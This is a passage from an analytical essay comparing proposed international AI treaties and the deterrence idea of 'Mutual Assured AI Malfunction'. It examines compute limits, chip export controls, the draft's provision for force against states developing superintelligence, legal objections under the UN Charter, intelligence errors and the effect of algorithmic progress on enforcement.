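Further training of existing models could not exceed 10²³ operations. The upper limit in the table is about a third of what DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. The roughly 760 H100s that the American rule of November 2026 allows without a licence would pass that upper limit in less than six weeks when running at 40% of their maximum speed.

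Members would have to move any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips (about $500,000 in 2025) into facilities open to inspectors. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, running at half their maximum speed in 8-bit arithmetic, would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. The coalition would also track new chips from the factory onwards.

The draft sets a "presumption of denial" on sales to non-parties of AI chips and the machines that make them. Members could sell non-parties other chips made with 28-nanometre or more advanced technology only with the coalition's authorisation and tracking. This rule would cover the processors in modern phones, so non-parties would depend on the coalition for much more than AI. They could still rent monitored chips in member countries, but Scher and colleagues suggest members could stop this too.

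A member could leave with a year's notice, but it would first have to hand over or disable its large clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. This makes it harder for a state to join, collect chips and leave. It may also discourage states that already have many chips from joining, since they would be putting those chips at risk.

Article 12 is the draft's most far-reaching provision. It lets a member take "Protective Actions" that are "necessary and proportionate" if there is "credible evidence" that any state, member or not, is developing superintelligence or is about to. These actions include sabotaging computers, seizing chips and attacking data centres with military force. Except in emergencies, the member must first try milder measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. It must also explain publicly what it is attacking and when it will stop, and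 it may not use the attack to take territory or change a government.

Meeting the first condition for an attack might take little evidence, because the draft presumes that anyone who exceeds its training limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence. A non-party that trained an ordinary chatbot as large as DeepSeek's V3 could therefore meet that condition, although the attacker would still have to show that force was necessary and proportionate.

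### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that states will threaten each other's AI projects even without a treaty. It calls this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that loses control of a very powerful AI endangers every other state, and one that keeps control may be able to dominate them. Rivals therefore have a reason to stop such a project before it succeeds, by secretly disrupting the training run or, at the extreme, bombing the data centre.

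Hendrycks and colleagues believe this already describes relations between the leading AI powers. They would withhold chips mainly from terrorists and small pariah states, and rely on the threat of sabotage to restrain great powers. The table compares their view with the three proposed agreements.

| Proposal | What a state outside the rules loses | What it gains by accepting them | Who decides that it is in breach |
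|---|---|---|---|
| Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement | Large purchases of the most advanced chips | Those chips | The agency monitors compliance, and members control their exports |
| O'Keefe's Chips for Peace | Advanced chips, and possibly cloud computing and high-risk models | Chips, models and a share of the benefits | The organisation's experts and other members |
| The draft by Scher and colleagues | AI chips, free purchase of other advanced chips and, in the last resort, its data centres | Monitored use of AI chips | The member that takes action, with a review by the Executive Council |
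| Deterrence as Hendrycks and colleagues describe it | Any project that rivals see as a bid for dominance | Its rivals leave its data centres alone | Each rival, from its own intelligence |

### How AI differs from the ozone case

AI chips have far fewer suppliers than CFCs had. Belfield points out that many steps in making the chips depend on one to three companies, whereas each item that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. A handful of governments could therefore cut a non-party off from most of the supply immediately, without waiting for other countries to join.

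Chinese chips are the main gap in such a boycott. The draft by Scher and colleagues would close that gap by making China a founder, an advantage over the two agreements that may begin without China. But the draft depends on a bargain that neither government announced at their November 2026 summit.

Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, presents another problem because China would not accept it as a member state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying Taiwan's position under the NPT. Taiwan has not joined that treaty, but it considers itself bound by the principles and admits international inspectors under an arrangement with the United States. Like the Montreal Protocol's exemption, this approach lets members deal normally with a non-party that follows the rules.

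Military value makes staying out of an AI treaty more attractive. A country that gave up CFCs could still have refrigerators, but one that gave up the most capable AI might fear that a rival would use such AI in a war. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has almost universal membership, yet three of the nine nuclear-armed states, India, Pakistan and Israel, built their weapons without joining it, and a fourth, North Korea, left and did the same.

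Customs officers cannot stop someone from copying a file the way they can stop a shipment of chemicals. Scher and colleagues accept that governments cannot feasibly keep people from using models whose weights developers have already published. Their limit on further training is meant only to prevent large changes to those models.

The ozone layer could recover even if a few small countries kept using CFCs, so the Montreal Protocol needed only trade restrictions. If the institute is right about superintelligence, a single country outside the treaty could cause a catastrophe for everyone. That belief explains why its draft includes a threat of force.

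### Force against a state that never consented

Refusing to sell chips to a non-party raises few legal difficulties, because a state can ordinarily decide what it exports, subject to the trade agreements it has signed. Attacking a data centre in a non-party's territory is harder to justify legally. The UN Charter forbids the use of force against other states, though Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs".

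Scher and colleagues rely on Article 51 of the UN Charter, which covers self-defence, and argue that the danger could develop too quickly for states to wait. Some governments and lawyers accept self-defence against an attack that is about to happen. But training a model is not an armed attack, and the developers may not intend to harm anyone. When Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 to prevent a future threat, the Security Council unanimously condemned the strike.

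The precedents cited in the draft do not establish a right to attack a state that never accepted the limits being enforced. They include the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's nuclear programme, the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in 2025, and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. Both countries were members of the NPT, and Iraq was also under disarmament orders from the Security Council. Under the draft, members promise not to treat a justified Protective Action as aggression, but that promise cannot bind a state that has not joined and comes under attack.

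The Security Council could authorise force against a non-party, and its binding decisions apply to every UN member. Its authorisation would be a much sounder legal basis, although any of the five permanent members could veto it.

Scher and colleagues say that they are not well versed in international law and offer the text as an illustration. They defend the threat of force on practical grounds, arguing that an explicit threat deters better than the unspoken ones in other agreements and lets the treaty limit how force is used. Those limits would be useful if states were going to attack anyway, but they do not make an attack lawful. A government unsure whether to join may also see them as permission for stronger states to bomb weaker ones.

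### Mistakes and escalation

If the coalition suspects a site in a member state, it can send inspectors. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors might visit aluminium smelters, for example, because these use about as much electricity as large data centres and could hide one. In a state outside the treaty, members would probably have to rely on satellites, informants and intercepted messages.

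A simple example shows how often that could lead them to the wrong place. Suppose that non-parties have 100 sites with high electricity use, of which two hide prohibited data centres. Intelligence agencies correctly identify 90% of hidden data centres but also wrongly suspect 5% of the innocent sites. On average they will suspect

2 × 0.9 + 98 × 0.05 = 6.7 sites,

of which 4.9, or almost three-quarters, are innocent. These figures are invented, and agencies could reduce the errors by gathering more evidence. But the draft lets members skip the milder steps in an emergency, when they would have the least time to do so.

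The review after an attack may also be weak. The Executive Council would decide by consensus whether the attack was justified, so if the United States or China had carried it out, that country could apparently block a finding against itself.

An attack could start a wider conflict. A state that loses a data centre may strike the attacker's data centres in return, and Iran's attacks in Bahrain and the UAE have shown that data centres make convenient targets. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to reduce this danger by making clear in advance how they will respond to particular actions. They also recommend building data centres far from cities and letting rivals see some of what happens inside them.

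These measures would help but are difficult to agree on. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves list defining the thresholds, signalling intentions and watching rivals' projects among the problems that have no purely technical solution. Secret sabotage has another weakness as a deterrent, because developers who blame a failed training run on a software fault have no reason to give up the project.

### Non-parties with a powerful protector

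A patron state may undercut the boycott by supplying a non-party with chips, or may threaten to defend the non-party. The draft by Scher and colleagues addresses part of this problem, because a patron that joined the coalition could no longer sell AI chips to the non-party.

A state that stays out would be harder to deal with if it had a patron outside the coalition. Russia, for instance, could veto a Security Council resolution against a state it protected, and its nuclear weapons would make an attack on that state very dangerous. Scher and colleagues expect a coalition led by the United States and China to have enough influence to bring other developers into the agreement or suppress their work. They also say powerful countries will join only if it suits their security and economic interests. They would let the agreement's Executive Council expand.

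Offering Russia a council seat with a veto might persuade it to join, but each additional veto makes it harder to approve an inspection or rule that a member has violated the treaty. The coalition would have to choose between leaving Russia out, where it could protect other states that refuse to join, and admitting it, which would let it block enforcement.

The United States or China might also protect a client state. Either could veto an inspection in a friendly member state. They couldn't veto another member's decision to attack a non-party, but few countries would risk attacking a state that either of them protects. Under Belfield's agreement, the United States might similarly be tempted to exempt a country whose investment it wants, such as the UAE.

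### Better algorithms and smaller clusters

Earlier calculations showed that an actor cut off from new chips can still reach today's leading capabilities as algorithms improve. A treaty would have the additional problem that inspectors must find ever smaller clusters. At half their maximum speed in 8-bit arithmetic, 16 H100s perform about 5 × 10²³ operations in a year. A run of 10²⁶ operations, which Belfield treats as the frontier in 2024, needs 200 times as many. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the 16 chips could match that run with a year's work after

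ln 200 ÷ ln 3 ≈ 4.8 years.

By then, a cluster small enough to escape the draft's monitoring could train a model that only the largest companies could have trained in 2024. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing power needed by a factor of 7.2, or about two years of ordinary progress.

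The draft treaty would ban research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. The leading companies employ an estimated 5,000 researchers, few enough for governments to keep track of many of them. The treaty would also offer asylum to people who report violations.

The ban would bind only states that join the treaty, so a state outside it could recruit researchers who wanted to continue their work. Scher and colleagues think legal restrictions would still slow such efforts greatly, because most researchers want to obey the law. They concede that a few people developing a different kind of AI on ordinary computers could be hard to find. If a state outside the treaty published its results, it would also help developers elsewhere.

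Belfield answers the same objection by arguing that existing export controls already encourage countries to smuggle chips, make their own and get by with less computing power. He judged that smuggling was small in scale and that independent chip production was years or decades away. His judgement about smuggling now looks doubtful, since Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

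He also says his proposals would be much less compelling if algorithms improved significantly or developers could train large models across scattered sites. His agreement does not restrict research, so members would have to keep lowering their computing limits, eventually to the level of computers that ordinary people own.
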